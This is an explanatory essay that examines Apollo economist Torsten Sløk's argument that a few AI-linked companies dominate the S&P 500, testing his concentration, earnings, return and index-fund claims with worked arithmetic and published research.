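# Torsten Sløk on the concentration of the S&amp;P 500 in a few AI-linked companies

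## Who is Torsten Sløk, and what is he warning about?

Torsten Sløk is the chief economist of Apollo Global Management, an American investment firm. Since 2024 he has argued that a few very large companies, most of them investing heavily in artificial intelligence, dominate the S&P 500, the standard index of large American companies. Many people put their savings into funds that copy this index to spread their money widely, but Sløk warns that these funds no longer provide that diversification.

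Sløk (Apollo's publications spell it Slok) has a doctorate in economics and studied at the University of Copenhagen and Princeton. He worked at the OECD in Paris and the International Monetary Fund in Washington, then spent 15 years as chief economist at Deutsche Bank, according to the biography at the end of *The extreme weight of AI in the S&P 500* (Slok, Shah and Galwankar, 2026). He joined Apollo in August 2020 and leads its analysis of the economy and markets. His work reflects his background in macroeconomics. He mostly charts ratios and shares of totals over decades, and seldom says much about any one company's products.

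Most of his public writing appears in the Daily Spark, a note that Apollo publishes every day, including weekends, usually with one chart and a few sentences. Apollo's archive of *The Daily Spark* (Slok, 2026) held 692 notes on 25 November 2026. Stock-market concentration is only one of his subjects. That same month, he also charted visits to the Statue of Liberty and the share of young Italians and Spaniards who live with their parents. In notes this short, Sløk typically credits Bloomberg for the data and states a "bottom line" but explains little about how he did the calculation, so a reader has to piece the argument together from many notes.

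Apollo invests largely outside the stock exchange. It published *The AI Concentration Problem*, a Daily Spark from early December 2026, on a website that also offers financial advisers its credit, equity, real-asset, sports and retirement businesses. A large part of the credit business is private credit, which consists of loans that investment funds make directly to companies, without a bank or the public bond market in between. Such holdings are known as "alternatives" to publicly traded shares and bonds. Apollo cautions in the small print to *The Year in 14 Sparks* (Slok, 2025) that they typically carry higher fees and tie up the investor's money for an indefinite period. If Sløk persuades someone to hold less of the S&P 500, that person becomes a possible customer of his employer. This is a reason to read his advice with care, but not to doubt his arithmetic.

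### How a company's weight grows without anyone trading

The S&P 500 is a cap-weighted index, meaning that each company counts in proportion to its market capitalisation, or market value, which is its share price times its number of shares. An index fund, or passive fund, holds the companies in an index in the same proportions as the index, so its managers don't pick stocks.

Suppose an index has three companies, and the share price of company A doubles while the other two stand still.

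| Company | Value before | Weight before | Value after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | 50% | $100 billion | 66.7% |
| B | $30 billion | 30% | $30 billion | 20% |
| C | $20 billion | 20% | $20 billion | 13.3% |

A saver with $1,000 in a fund that copies this index starts with $500 in A, $300 in B and $200 in C. After the rise, the saver has $1,000 in A and the same amounts as before in B and C. Those holdings are 66.7%, 20% and 13.3% of the new $1,500 total, which match the new index weights without the fund buying or selling anything. But the saver is now more exposed to A. A 30% fall in A would have cost 15% of the fund before the rise and would cost 20% of it now.

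An equal-weight index counts each company the same, so a fund that copies it has to sell some of A after the rise to bring the three holdings back into line. A cap-weighted fund, by contrast, needs to trade mainly when companies join or leave the index, issue new shares, or buy back old ones. Additions to the index matter for one of Sløk's later warnings, because a fund can make room for a very large new company only by selling a little of everything else.

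The real index behaves like the toy one. As the share prices of the biggest technology companies rose in the first half of 2024, their weights in the S&P 500 grew, which gave them more influence over the index, as Lincoln Daily News' *Nvidia's stunning gains increasingly power Wall Street's record run* described.

Fortune's *Apollo's chief economist calls the S&P 500 'vulnerable'* (2024) described index investing as the usual choice of ordinary savers. By June 2026, the three biggest passive S&P 500 funds held more than $2.6 trillion between them, according to *The Daily Spark* of 14 June (Slok, 2026). Sløk concluded from that number that mechanical flows of money, rather than anyone's judgement of what companies are worth, increasingly set prices. The size of the funds doesn't establish this. If savers in the example put in another $150, the fund spends $100 on A, $30 on B and $20 on C,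 which buys the same tiny fraction of each company. Index buying favours the giants only if buying the same fraction of every company raises the giants' prices more than the others', and that would need separate evidence.

### Two terms he relies on

The Magnificent Seven are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. The Bank of America analyst Michael Hartnett popularised the name in 2023 for a group of companies that were all pushing towards AI (Rogelberg, 2025, *The S&P 500 is 'extremely concentrated,' Apollo economist says*). Sløk switches between this group and a broader one, the ten largest companies in the index. In his January 2026 chart book, the top ten also included the chipmaker Broadcom and two companies that are not AI companies, the bank JPMorgan Chase and Warren Buffett's conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway.

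The price-earnings ratio, or P/E, is the share price divided by earnings per share. A $100 share in a company that earned $4 a share over the past year has a trailing P/E of 25. If analysts expect the company to earn $5 a share over the coming year, its forward P/E is 20. The forward P/E is lower than the trailing P/E when earnings are expected to grow, but its accuracy depends on the forecast. The trailing P/E uses actual profits, but it can become enormous when those profits are close to zero, and one such company can sharply raise the average of a group of ten. Sløk and colleagues use both versions, so it helps to check which one a chart shows.

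### The argument in four steps

Sløk's case, assembled from the notes, goes like this:

1. A few companies make up a record share of the index.
2. Those companies all depend on the same thing, the success of AI.
3. Their share prices assume high profits in the future.
4. So people who own the index carry a risk that they do not see.

Anyone can check the record share, which the chart book documents for market value, returns, earnings and capital spending. Sløk argues that this concentration is dangerous because the big companies share a common factor, a single influence that moves many holdings at once. Ten very large companies in unrelated industries would still offer a fair amount of protection, since a bad year for one would have little bearing on the rest.

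He extends this idea beyond shares. In Apollo's *One Factor Driving All Returns*, he says that AI drives the stock market and takes up most of venture capital. He says it also increasingly drives the bond market, because the hyperscalers, the companies that build the largest data centres, are borrowing more. He later wrote, on 19 November 2026, that anyone with a view on shares or credit in 2027 is implicitly making an assumption about the pace of data-centre construction.

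Sløk told Rogelberg that these are "seven very, very different companies", and that people were starting to talk about a Magnificent Six or even Five as Apple and Tesla fell behind. This is in some tension with treating them as a single bet, although companies with different products can still rise and fall with the same enthusiasm among investors. But some AI news ought to push their shares in opposite directions. If Microsoft and Meta decided to buy fewer chips, Nvidia would lose sales while its customers saved cash. Checking whether the shares move together requires data on returns, not just a list of who works on AI.

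Such a list has at least become harder to dispute. *The AI Boom Is America's Bubble and Europe's Problem* (Bertoldi and Buti, 2026) lists the ten largest American companies after the rocket company SpaceX went public. The bank and the conglomerate had dropped out, and SpaceX and the memory-chip maker Micron had joined. The two economists, who have no connection with Apollo's notes, described all ten companies as operating in AI.

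In June 2024, Sløk pointed out that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 had a much bigger share of the index's market value than of its earnings. He read this as a sign that the market was "record bullish" about their future profits. A year later, in Apollo's *S&P 500 Returns Extremely Concentrated*, he asked whether the Magnificent Seven are correctly priced and whether they will be the best AI investments of the next five to ten years. Lincoln Daily News had reported in 2024 that many investors thought the companies had earned their size through strong profits and dominant market positions.

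Some of Sløk's evidence supports that side. In Apollo's *Equity Investors are Dramatically Overexposed to AI*, he shows that analysts had raised their 2026 profit forecasts for the Magnificent Seven but had not changed them for the S&P 493, the other companies in the index. He takes this as proof of dependence on AI, and it is, but higher profit forecasts are also an ordinary reason for the seven companies' share prices to have risen.

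A reader can accept Sløk's warning that index funds have become less diversified without accepting that the largest companies are in a bubble. Even if those companies are priced correctly, an index concentrated in them has a wider range of possible outcomes, both good and bad. Sløk conceded in Apollo's *Extreme Concentration in Returns in the S&P 500* (2024) that if Nvidia keeps rising "then things are fine", while if it falls the index takes a heavy hit. Investors would have reason to expect the bad outcome more than the good one only if the companies were overpriced.

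"There is little diversification today when buying the S&P 500," Sløk writes in Apollo's *The S&P 500 Diversification Illusion*. He argues that the portfolio depends on Nvidia's earnings, even though investors have the impression of owning 500 different stocks. Investors could plausibly miss this because the weights shift without their approval. In Apollo's *Public Markets Are More Exposed to AI Than Ever Before*, he gives the example of a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds in 2019 that, left alone, had become roughly 80% shares and 20% bonds by 2025. He attributes the shift to the Magnificent Seven, although any strong run in shares would have had the same effect.

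This evidence shows what people hold but not whether they know it, and the funds publish their largest positions. "A risk that they do not see" is probably a fair description for a saver who picked a default retirement fund years ago, but much less so for a pension fund with a staff of analysts. Sløk isn't telling anyone to get out altogether. He told Rogelberg that people should have some exposure to the S&P 500 and "certainly" some to AI.

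### How the message developed

Sløk used the word "bubble" almost from the start. His warning was first about one company's shares, then widened to the top ten companies, and by 2026 included bonds and foreign stock markets.

- **February 2024:** Apollo was already calling AI a bubble worse than the dot-com era, as Hetzner (2024), in *As Nvidia hits $2 trillion*, reported.
- **12 June 2024:** Sløk warned that the index's dependence on Nvidia left investors vulnerable to headlines about a single stock, a note that Ma (2024) covered for Fortune three days later.
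- **30 June 2024:** He pointed to the gap between the top ten's share of market value and their share of earnings, which Ma (2024), in *A divergence in the stock market is now the biggest*, reported the same day.
- **July 2025:** He compared the AI boom unfavourably with the technology bubble of the 1990s, and Morris (2025), in *Apollo's chief economist warns the AI bubble is even worse*, brought the comparison to a wide audience.
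- **January 2026:** Slok and colleagues released their chart book, an update of a collection that he had promoted in Apollo's *Extreme Concentration in the S&P 500* with data to July 2025.
- **14 March 2026:** In Apollo's *S&P 500 Concentration Approaching 50%*, which the investment blog post *When Diversified Isn't Diversified* (2026) picked up the next day, he warned that adding Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX would make the index more top-heavy still.
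- **June 2026:** He wrote *AI and Financial Stability* (Slok, 2026) for the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, where he said that AI would affect financial stability whether it overdelivered or underdelivered, according to Reuters' *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026).
- **19 June 2026:** In *Strip Out AI and Energy, and the S&P 500 Is Down* (Slok, 2026) he attributed all of the index's gains since January to those two corners of the market.
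- **18 August 2026:** In *How Diversified Is Your Portfolio, Really?* (Slok, 2026) he described AI as the hidden link between holdings in different sectors and asset classes, and recommended private credit among other remedies.
- **Mid-October 2026:** With AI-related assets falling, he named the correction "The AI Reset" in Apollo's *Could an AI Reset Expose a Stagflationary Economy?*
- **Late October 2026:** He wrote in Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* that AI had brought no financial payoff to other American companies, a claim that TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026) took up.
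- **20 November 2026:** Sløk argued that high-quality corporate bonds had become more attractive than shares.
- **23 November 2026:** He extended the warning to funds that hold the whole world's stock market by market value, calling them a growing bet on AI.
- **Early December 2026:** *The AI Concentration Problem* opens with factor investing, the practice of choosing shares by traits such as growth, momentum or value, and its lesson that nobody should depend on just one of them.

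## How concentrated is the index by his measures?

Sløk is right that ten companies make up an unusually large part of the S&P 500, and people with no link to Apollo report a similar figure. His numbers on profits and returns need more care, and his projection that their share could approach 50% fails on simple arithmetic.

### Market value

The ten largest companies held 35% of the index's market value in June 2024, according to the note that Ma covered. Apollo put the share at almost 40% by March 2026, and in June Sløk told the central bankers at Sintra that it was more than 40%. A month later he was again using about 40%, and he counted nine of the ten companies as closely tied to AI, according to 许 in *AI时代的新60/40*. In *It's a Concentrated World*, Carlson (2026), a portfolio manager at an American wealth-management firm, put the share at almost 40% on 6 September, up from 17% in 2015.

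So the share has more than doubled in about a decade but has barely moved since the spring of 2026. A few weeks' trading could easily explain the difference between "almost" and "more than" 40%. Sløk calls the level a record, based on data that go back to 1990.

Today's index is unusual more for how many giant companies it has at once than for the size of the largest. In their January 2026 chart book, Sløk and colleagues rank the weight of the largest company in each year since 1981. Apple in 2023 comes first and Nvidia in 2025 second, both below 8%, and IBM in 1984 is not far down the list. They try to capture the number of giants by adding up the weights of all companies above 3% of the index, and that total is also at a record. But the total can jump when the index has hardly changed, because a company that grows from 2.9% to 3.1% of the index adds 3.1 points to it.

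The top-ten share also isn't a measure of exposure to AI, because it can include a bank and leave out dozens of smaller AI companies. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, counted 41 AI-related companies, which made up 48.68% of the index in October 2026. His list, which he took from J.P. Morgan's Michael Cembalest, has 29 companies that work directly on AI, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. Someone who doesn't count utilities as AI companies would get a lower number. But Bianco's approach fits Sløk's argument better than Sløk's own top-ten share does, because the argument is about the companies' shared exposure to AI, not their size.

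A 40% share is not especially high by international standards. Carlson reproduces a chart by Cembalest in which only Japan and India have less concentrated stock markets than the United States. In South Korea, the top ten companies make up around 80% of the market, and two of them make up almost half. The comparison offers some reassurance that a market can function at 40%, but little to American savers, who probably never considered the Korean market diversified.

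American companies also dominate the funds that hold shares worldwide. On 23 November 2026 Sløk put the US at roughly 75% of the value of developed stock markets, up from about 50% in 2008. At that share, if ten companies make up 40% of the S&P 500, they make up a little under 30% of a developed-world fund.

### The effective number of stocks

The top-ten share treats ten equal giants and one colossus with nine smaller followers as the same thing. The effective number of stocks separates them. To calculate it, square each company's weight, add up the squares, and divide one by the result:

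N = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w₅₀₀²)

N would be 500 if all 500 companies had the same weight, and 1 if one company were the entire index. Squaring makes large weights count far more than small ones. A 4% company adds 0.0016 to the sum, while a 0.1% company adds 0.000001.

The table works through three invented indices of 500 companies. In each, the 490 smaller companies split their part equally.

| Weights of the ten largest | Top-ten share | Sum of squares | Effective number |
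|---|---|---|---|
| 4% each | 40% | 0.0167 | 60 |
| 8%, 7%, 6%, 4%, 4%, 3%, 2.5%, 2%, 2%, 1.5% | 40% | 0.0214 | 47 |
| 5% each | 50% | 0.0255 | 39 |

The first two indices have the same top-ten share, but the second is clearly more concentrated. Raising each of the top ten companies from 4% to 5% of the index increases the top-ten share by a quarter and cuts the effective number by a third. In the real S&P 500, sizes vary among the giants and among the smaller companies, so the effective number is lower than an equal split of the same top-ten share would give.

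Sløk and colleagues call this measure "effective membership", and their chart of it since 1990 shows concentration now at its highest. They describe it as the number of stocks "truly moving the benchmark". That is a bit loose, because the 490 smaller companies in the first index above still hold 60% of the money, and a bad year for all of them would pull the index down a great deal. Yet they contribute only about 4% of the sum of squares, so they barely affect the effective number.

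The formula also doesn't account for what the companies do. Sixty equal holdings score 60 whether they are all chipmakers or unrelated businesses. The score is therefore not evidence for or against the idea that the largest companies are all one bet on AI.

### Has the gap between value and earnings closed?

Sløk based his June 2024 warning on the gap between the top ten companies' 35% share of the index's market value and their 23% share of its earnings, which he wrote "has never been bigger". These shares imply that the top ten's P/E was 1.52 times the index's (35/23), while the P/E of the other companies was 0.84 times the index's (65/77). Investors were therefore paying 1.8 times as much for a dollar of profit at a top-ten company as for a dollar of profit elsewhere in the index.

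By contrast, Carlson's September 2026 post reproduces a J.P. Morgan chart in which the top ten companies account for almost 40% of both the index's market value and its earnings. He concludes that their weights make sense. If both shares are 40%, investors pay no more for each dollar of the top ten's earnings than for each dollar of the other companies' earnings, and Sløk's 2024 argument no longer applies.

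Carlson doesn't define "earnings", and neither did Sløk in the note that Ma quoted. The definition affects the result because forecast profits give a larger share to companies that analysts expect to grow quickly. The growth rates in the January chart book, from the data company FactSet, provide one way to check whether the gap could have closed under a single definition. The 2026 figures were forecasts.

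| Growth in earnings | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnificent Seven | 34% | 37% | 21% | 24% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | −3% | 6% | 10% | 11% |

With 23% of earnings, the top ten earned about 30 cents for every dollar the other companies earned. With 40%, they would earn about 67 cents, so their profits would have to rise 2.2-fold relative to the other companies' profits. In the table, the Magnificent Seven's profits rise only 1.6-fold relative to other companies' profits over 2024, 2025 and 2026 combined. The same relative growth would lift the top ten's share from 23% to about 32%. To reach 40%, the top ten's profits would have had to grow by around 74% in 2026 alone.

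This check is rough because the seven companies and the ten are different groups, and membership of the ten changes. Profits in 2026 may also have beaten the forecasts by a wide margin. Still, I think the gap has narrowed a lot, and that some of its apparent disappearance comes from different definitions or a different list of companies.

 

Sløk's later chart book also shows the top ten's shares of earnings and market value both at record highs. In *The Case for Value Over Growth Is Building* (Slok, 2026), a note of 28 June, he wrote that the Magnificent Seven's valuation premium was shrinking and their earnings growth was converging with that of the S&P 493. Converging growth rates don't make the index less dependent on the seven, though, because their share of total profits keeps rising as long as their profits grow even slightly faster than the rest.

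The giants' current profits also depend partly on accounting timing. When Nvidia sells chips to Microsoft, Nvidia books the income at once, while Microsoft spreads the cost over several years. This raises the two companies' combined profits during a building boom, and the effect fades when the building slows.

### How widely has profit growth spread?

Apollo measured changes in 2026 profit forecasts from "Liberation Day", the day in April 2025 when President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. Sløk found that only the Magnificent Seven's forecasts had risen since then. Forecasts for the S&P 493 were flat, and he concluded from this that the outlook for the rest of the economy was "much more bearish".

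That goes too far, because an unchanged forecast can still be a forecast of growth. In the table above, analysts expect the rest of the index to increase its profits by 11% in 2026. Analysts also tend to start out too optimistic and lower their forecasts as the year approaches, so a steady forecast is, if anything, mildly good news.

His evidence on profit margins, meaning profit as a percentage of sales, is stronger. The Magnificent Seven's margins rose from about 15% to 25% between early 2023 and early 2026, while those of the S&P 493 stayed around 10%, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. In *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (Slok, 2026), published on 9 August, Sløk went through the other industries:

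- Health care margins have halved since 2015.
- Margins are stuck near 6% for consumer staples, such as food and household goods, and near 8% for consumer discretionary companies, which sell things people can put off buying.
- Energy and materials companies have lost most of the gains they made in 2022 and 2023.
- Real estate margins are flat.

He put the few real improvements down to an ordinary economic recovery.

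These figures show that AI has not visibly raised margins outside technology, but it may still have had an effect. Whatever halved health care margins was large enough to hide a modest saving from AI, and companies in competitive industries often pass savings on to customers as lower prices. Sløk wrote in *AI* (Slok, 2026), on 30 June, that the value of AI companies rests "entirely" on the promise of higher margins across the S&P 493. But AI companies also sell to consumers, governments and firms outside the index, so they could do well even if margins across the S&P 493 rise less than promised.

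The most widely shared version of this argument differs from the original note, in which Apollo reported zero financial payoff "outside of tech". On 25 October 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Apollo's Chief Economist Says AI Gains Are Confined to the Mag 7* (2026) reproduced a social media post in which Kalshi, a prediction market, said Sløk had found zero payoff "outside Mag 7".

The difference matters because Broadcom and Micron are technology companies that sell heavily to AI data centres, and neither is one of the seven. According to 许, Sløk had said in July that the companies profiting from AI were mainly the makers of chips and other data-centre hardware. But Sløk had also made the connection to the Magnificent Seven before Kalshi did. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted him as seeing "no signs of AI in profit margins or earnings expectations" outside the group. He has used both boundaries, and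 "outside of tech" is easier to defend.

### Returns and investment spending

The ten largest companies accounted for 55% of the increase in the S&P 500's market value since 1 January 2021, according to the chart book. The calculation uses the ten largest companies at the end of the period, which guarantees a high percentage.

Suppose an index holds twenty companies worth $10 billion each, and over five years ten of them double in value by luck while the others don't change. The ten largest companies at the end would have supplied all of the gain, while ten picked at random at the start would have supplied about half of it. By Sløk's method, the index would appear to depend entirely on ten companies, even though nothing about it made it dependent on those ten in particular.

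The real giants were not picked by luck alone, and many were already huge in 2021. The S&P 500 rose by a little over 80% in the five years to the end of 2025. If the ten finished with 40% of the index and supplied 55% of the gain, they must have started with about 28%, so they would have supplied 28% of the gain just by growing as fast as the rest of the index. Their outperformance accounts for the other 27 points, which is still a lot, but only about half of the 55%.

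Measuring concentration by share of the index's gain is even less reliable over short periods. Ma reported that Nvidia alone accounted for more than a third of the index's rise in the first part of 2024. In June 2026, Sløk attributed all of that year's gain to AI and energy because everything else had fallen slightly. When some stocks fall, those that rise can account for more than 100% of the net gain. If the net gain is close to zero, even a small group of stocks can appear to account for several times the total.

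A chart in the same book shows that the gap between the best- and worst-performing sectors of the S&P 500 was smaller in 2025 than in any other year since 1991. Sector averages can hide big differences between companies, but one would expect a larger gap if technology were far outperforming every other industry.

In a chart by Slok and colleagues, the Magnificent Seven's share of all capital expenditure by S&P 500 companies stays below 35% from 2019 to 2025. According to Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us*, analysts expect the hyperscalers, a slightly different group, to spend about $1 trillion in 2026, so the share has probably risen since 2025.

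### Could three new companies bring the share to 50%?

In March 2026 Sløk wrote that the top-ten share could approach 50% if Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX joined the index later in the year. Call the value of the existing index 100, of which the top ten hold 40, and call the combined value of the newcomers E. The newcomers add to the giants' total, but they also add to the size of the index:

(40 + E) / (100 + E) = 0.5

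Solving this gives E = 20, so the three companies would have to be worth a fifth of the existing index. The S&P 500 was worth roughly $65 trillion in late October 2026, which makes E about $13 trillion.

Two of the three companies now trade on the stock market, SpaceX since June and Anthropic since November. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they opened at $111.50 on 19 November (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). The shares closed that day at $97.17 (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record*, 2026), which implies a value of about $1.75 trillion. At that value, SpaceX and OpenAI would have to be worth more than $11 trillion together.

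If all three are instead worth $1.75 trillion, E is about 8 and the share is 44.5%. That figure counts thirteen companies, the old top ten plus the three newcomers, so a true top ten would leave out the three smallest. Carlson noted that every company in the top ten was worth at least $1 trillion, so those three make up at least 4.6 percentage points of the index. Without them, the top-ten share is about 40%, almost the same as before the newcomers joined.

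The index rules make the near-term effect even smaller. S&P weights companies by float, the shares that outside investors can freely trade, not by full market value. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its offering and SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If only the shares sold to raise that money counted, the two companies together would make up about 0.3% of the index. Their weights would grow as early investors and employees became free to sell.

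None of the three is likely to join in 2026 anyway. S&P normally requires a company to have traded for twelve months and to have made a profit over its latest four quarters. In June it refused to change its entry requirements, as BNN Bloomberg's *SpaceX denied fast index entry by S&P 500* (2026) reported. Under the twelve-month rule, SpaceX has to wait until June 2027 and Anthropic until November 2027. OpenAI's twelve months can't start until it goes public. It had not done so by 20 November, when ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) described Anthropic as the first major AI lab to go public.

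## Does this concentration make index funds riskier?

This concentration makes index funds riskier, but by less than the ten largest companies' share of the index suggests. An S&P 500 fund now loses more when its largest holdings fall, and its results depend more on AI. Its overall volatility has not necessarily increased much.

Sløk has singled out Nvidia as a danger to index investors, both in the June 2024 note that Ma (2024) covered in *Nvidia alone accounts for more than a third* and in Apollo's *The S&P 500 Diversification Illusion*. At Sintra in June 2026, he told central bankers about a broader risk. Because index funds all hold the AI companies at index weight, he said, many portfolios that look diversified could lose money at once if competition, regulation or slow adoption led investors to reassess AI.

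### What a fall in the giants would cost

If the ten largest companies fall 30% and the rest don't change, an index in which they make up 40% falls 12%. If they make up 20%, slightly above the 2015 level, it falls 6%. A 30% fall in Nvidia alone, at a weight of 8%, lowers the index by 2.4%, an amount it can lose in an ordinary bad week.

The other companies' share prices rarely stay the same, though. The table shows how the index changes when the top ten fall 30% and the others rise or fall.

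| The other companies | Index with a 40% top-ten share | Index with a 20% top-ten share |
|---|---|---|
| Rise 10% | −6% | +2% |
| Stand still | −12% | −6% |
| Fall 10% | −18% | −14% |
| Fall 20% | −24% | −22% |

Concentration hurts index fund investors most when only the largest companies' shares fall. In a general crash it makes little difference, because smaller companies' shares lose almost as much.

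### Company risk and AI risk

Owning many stocks protects against trouble at a single company, such as a failed product or a lawsuit. Suppose each stock has a volatility of 30%, meaning that its yearly return typically lands within 30 percentage points of its average, and that the stocks' returns are unrelated. The index's volatility is then 30% divided by the square root of the effective number of stocks, which gives 3.9% for an effective number of 60 and 1.3% for 500 equal holdings. So company-specific risk is perhaps three times what it would be with an equal split, but it is still small.

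Real stocks do tend to rise and fall together. If every pair has the same correlation ρ (0 means unrelated, 1 means in lockstep), the formula becomes:

index volatility = 30% × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

More holdings shrink only the second term.

| Correlation | 500 equal holdings | Effective number of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| 0.2 | 13.5% | 13.9% |
| 0.3 | 16.5% | 16.7% |
| 0.5 | 21.2% | 21.4% |

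A correlation of about 0.3 between two stocks' returns is realistic. *Passive Investing and the Rise of Mega-Firms* (Jiang, Vayanos and Zheng, 2025) calibrates a model with data in which the market's movements explain on average 29.7% of the variation in a stock's monthly returns. If the market is all that stocks have in common, a typical pair has a correlation of about 0.3. At that level, going from 500 equal holdings to an effective 60 adds only a quarter of a percentage point to the index's volatility, while a rise in the correlation from 0.3 to 0.5 adds almost five points. Sløk's case therefore depends on how closely the large companies' share prices move together, which his charts of index weights don't show.

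The formula treats all pairs alike, but Sløk is concerned that AI companies form a bloc. In a hypothetical index, the AI bloc has a volatility of 25%, everything else has 15%, and the correlation between the two is 0.5. If the AI bloc's weight rises from 20% to 40%, the index's volatility rises only from 15.1% to 16.5%. But the bloc's share of the index's variance, the square of volatility, rises from 24% to 54%, so the fund owner's risk depends much more on AI companies.

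### Do the large companies move together?

Many large companies depend on the same AI spending. In *Has Artificial Intelligence Made Market Concentration Less Risky?*, Dallas, the chief investment strategist at the advisory firm Cambridge Associates, cites a basket of 48 large companies that benefit from AI investment, including makers of chips and electrical equipment, metals producers and utilities. The basket beat the market by 174 percentage points from the start of 2024 and supplied 42% of the market's return over the latest twelve months. Although these companies are in different industries, much of their growth comes from five hyperscalers. Dallas put the five hyperscalers' 2026 capital spending at $760 billion, and later forecasts are higher.

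The hyperscalers may not be able to keep spending at this rate. Dallas estimates that they could have almost $2 trillion of property and equipment by 2030. Writing that off over five years would cost about $400 billion a year, roughly their combined profits in 2025. If they cut back, their suppliers would all lose sales at the same time. Peter Oppenheimer of Goldman Sachs wrote in August that technology shares may be in an "earnings bubble" but not a valuation bubble (Fortune, 2026). In that case, the shares could look reasonably priced against today's profits and still fall a long way, because the profits would not last.

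Several widely quoted figures are weaker evidence about the risk of index funds than they seem. The index provider FTSE Russell reported that fewer than 15 companies, almost all tied to AI, produced over half of the return on a global share index between its April low and June 2026 (InvestmentNews, *AI rally papers over a fragile market as old hedges stop working*, 2026). That figure measures which companies gained, not how closely their share prices move together. Two stocks can both double in a year while often moving in opposite directions from day to day.

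AI companies' shares sometimes move in different directions. A speaker in a T. Rowe Price discussion attributed more than 80% of the year's global share returns to AI stocks, but also cited a 10% fall in Micron and an 8% rise in Meta as examples of recent daily moves. The index also includes companies that AI threatens. On 24 November, Sløk wrote that software shares had sold off because of AI disruption and high interest rates. Bad news for AI could help some of those companies, which would reduce an index fund's losses.

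BCA Research, an investment research firm, usefully asks how many factors drive the stocks, rather than how few companies dominate the market. Answering that well requires measuring how closely the largest companies' returns move together after removing the market's overall movements. Sløk does not give this figure in the Sintra paper or in his notes on diversification. The case for a common factor is strong for companies that sell chips and equipment to data centres, but weaker for the whole index, which also contains their customers and the businesses that AI may displace.

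### Do index funds push up the giants?

Sløk's second reason for thinking index funds are risky is that they may inflate the prices of the companies they hold. In Apollo's *When Three Passive Funds Become the Market*, the June 2026 note about three funds with more than $2.6 trillion, he wrote that "mechanical flows" increasingly set prices. But the three funds own only about 4% of the S&P 500, which is worth roughly $65 trillion. Their size also doesn't show how much they buy or sell, and a fund that does neither has no effect on that day's price.

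Those three funds are only part of the money that follows indices. *Assessing the Impact of Passive Investing over Time* (von Moltke and Sløk, 2024) collects better estimates. Index funds managed 16% of the American stock market in 2021. The economists Chinco and Sammon put the passive share at 33.5% that year, based on how much trading takes place when a stock joins or leaves an index. Their figure also includes pension funds and others that copy an index without using an index fund. Sløk told the Sintra audience that passive funds hold the majority of US equity fund assets, but that total excludes shares that people and institutions own directly.

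Index funds buy the same fraction of every company, so none of this explains why they would favour the giants. For that reason Klement, who writes about investment research, long doubted that they did, until he read Jiang and colleagues' paper.

Their explanation starts with a giant company that is so popular with amateur investors that professional funds bet against it. Some savers then move from professional funds to index funds, which buy the company. The remaining professionals have to make a larger bet against it. This would carry little risk with a small company, but a giant company's own ups and downs can seriously hurt them, so they will do it only at a higher stock price. The higher price makes the stock's swings larger in dollars, which makes the bet riskier still and pushes the price up again.

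In the model, a switch from active to passive funds has no effect on prices if the index covers the whole market and there are no amateur investors. If the index holds only large companies and amateurs favour half of them, the switch raises the share prices of that half by about 10% and those of the other half by 2%.

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on 99 quarters of data from 1996 to 2020. For each quarter, they measured the change in the share of the S&P 500 held by funds that track it. When this change was higher by 0.09% of the index's value, a typical swing, the 50 largest companies beat the index by an extra 0.53% in that quarter, and the ten largest by an extra 0.69%. They found no such effect in an index of small companies, which fits their explanation.

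Adding up the quarterly effects, they estimate that passive investing raised the share price of a company that stayed in the top 50 throughout by 29% relative to the index. This is probably too high, because their own model gives 0% to 4% and they acknowledge that part of the measured effect may later reverse. The top 50 companies lagged the index by an average of 0.17% a quarter in this period, so the estimate implies that those companies would have lagged by more without the index funds.

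The causation could also be reversed, with savers putting money into S&P 500 funds because the largest companies are doing well. The researchers partly address this by showing that these companies also tend to beat the index at the start of each month, when retirement contributions arrive from people's pay. But the data end in 2020, before the AI boom, so they can't show how much of Nvidia's rise came from index funds.

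In *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?*, Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche (2025) studied how far other investors make up for those who stop paying attention to prices. They used large American institutions' quarterly holdings reports to estimate how strongly each institution responds to a change in price. Institutions trade more aggressively when the investors around them are less responsive, but this offsets only two-thirds of the effect. According to von Moltke and Sløk, the passive share rose from 19% to 41% over about two decades, which would have made demand for stocks 32% less responsive to prices if nobody had adapted. Because other investors did adapt, demand became 11% less responsive. A purchase that once moved a stock's price by 1% would now move it by about 1.12%.

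Both papers support a modest version of Sløk's claim. Index funds probably make prices somewhat more sensitive to money coming in and out, especially the giants' prices, but they are far from setting prices. Jiang and colleagues also cite two other studies that found no significant effect on market efficiency. The added company-specific risk is small. In Jiang and colleagues' data, an unusually strong quarter of inflows goes with a 3.6% increase in the giants' company-specific volatility, which would take a stock from 30% to about 31%.

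### What could investors hold instead?

The traditional answer is a "60/40" portfolio, with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds that hold their value when shares fall. On 3 August 2026, Slok (2026) called it "broken", arguing that AI now drives shares and worries about government debt drive bonds, so both could fall together. Bonds do appear to protect less than they did. According to MarketVector, an index provider that was promoting its own alternatives, the correlation between an S&P 500 fund and a US government bond fund was +0.27 over the year to August 2026, compared with an average of about −0.40 from 2009 to 2021.

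But "broken" is too strong. If shares have a volatility of 16% and bonds 6%, that change in correlation raises the volatility of a 60/40 portfolio from 8.9% to 10.5%, which is still much less than the volatility of holding only shares.

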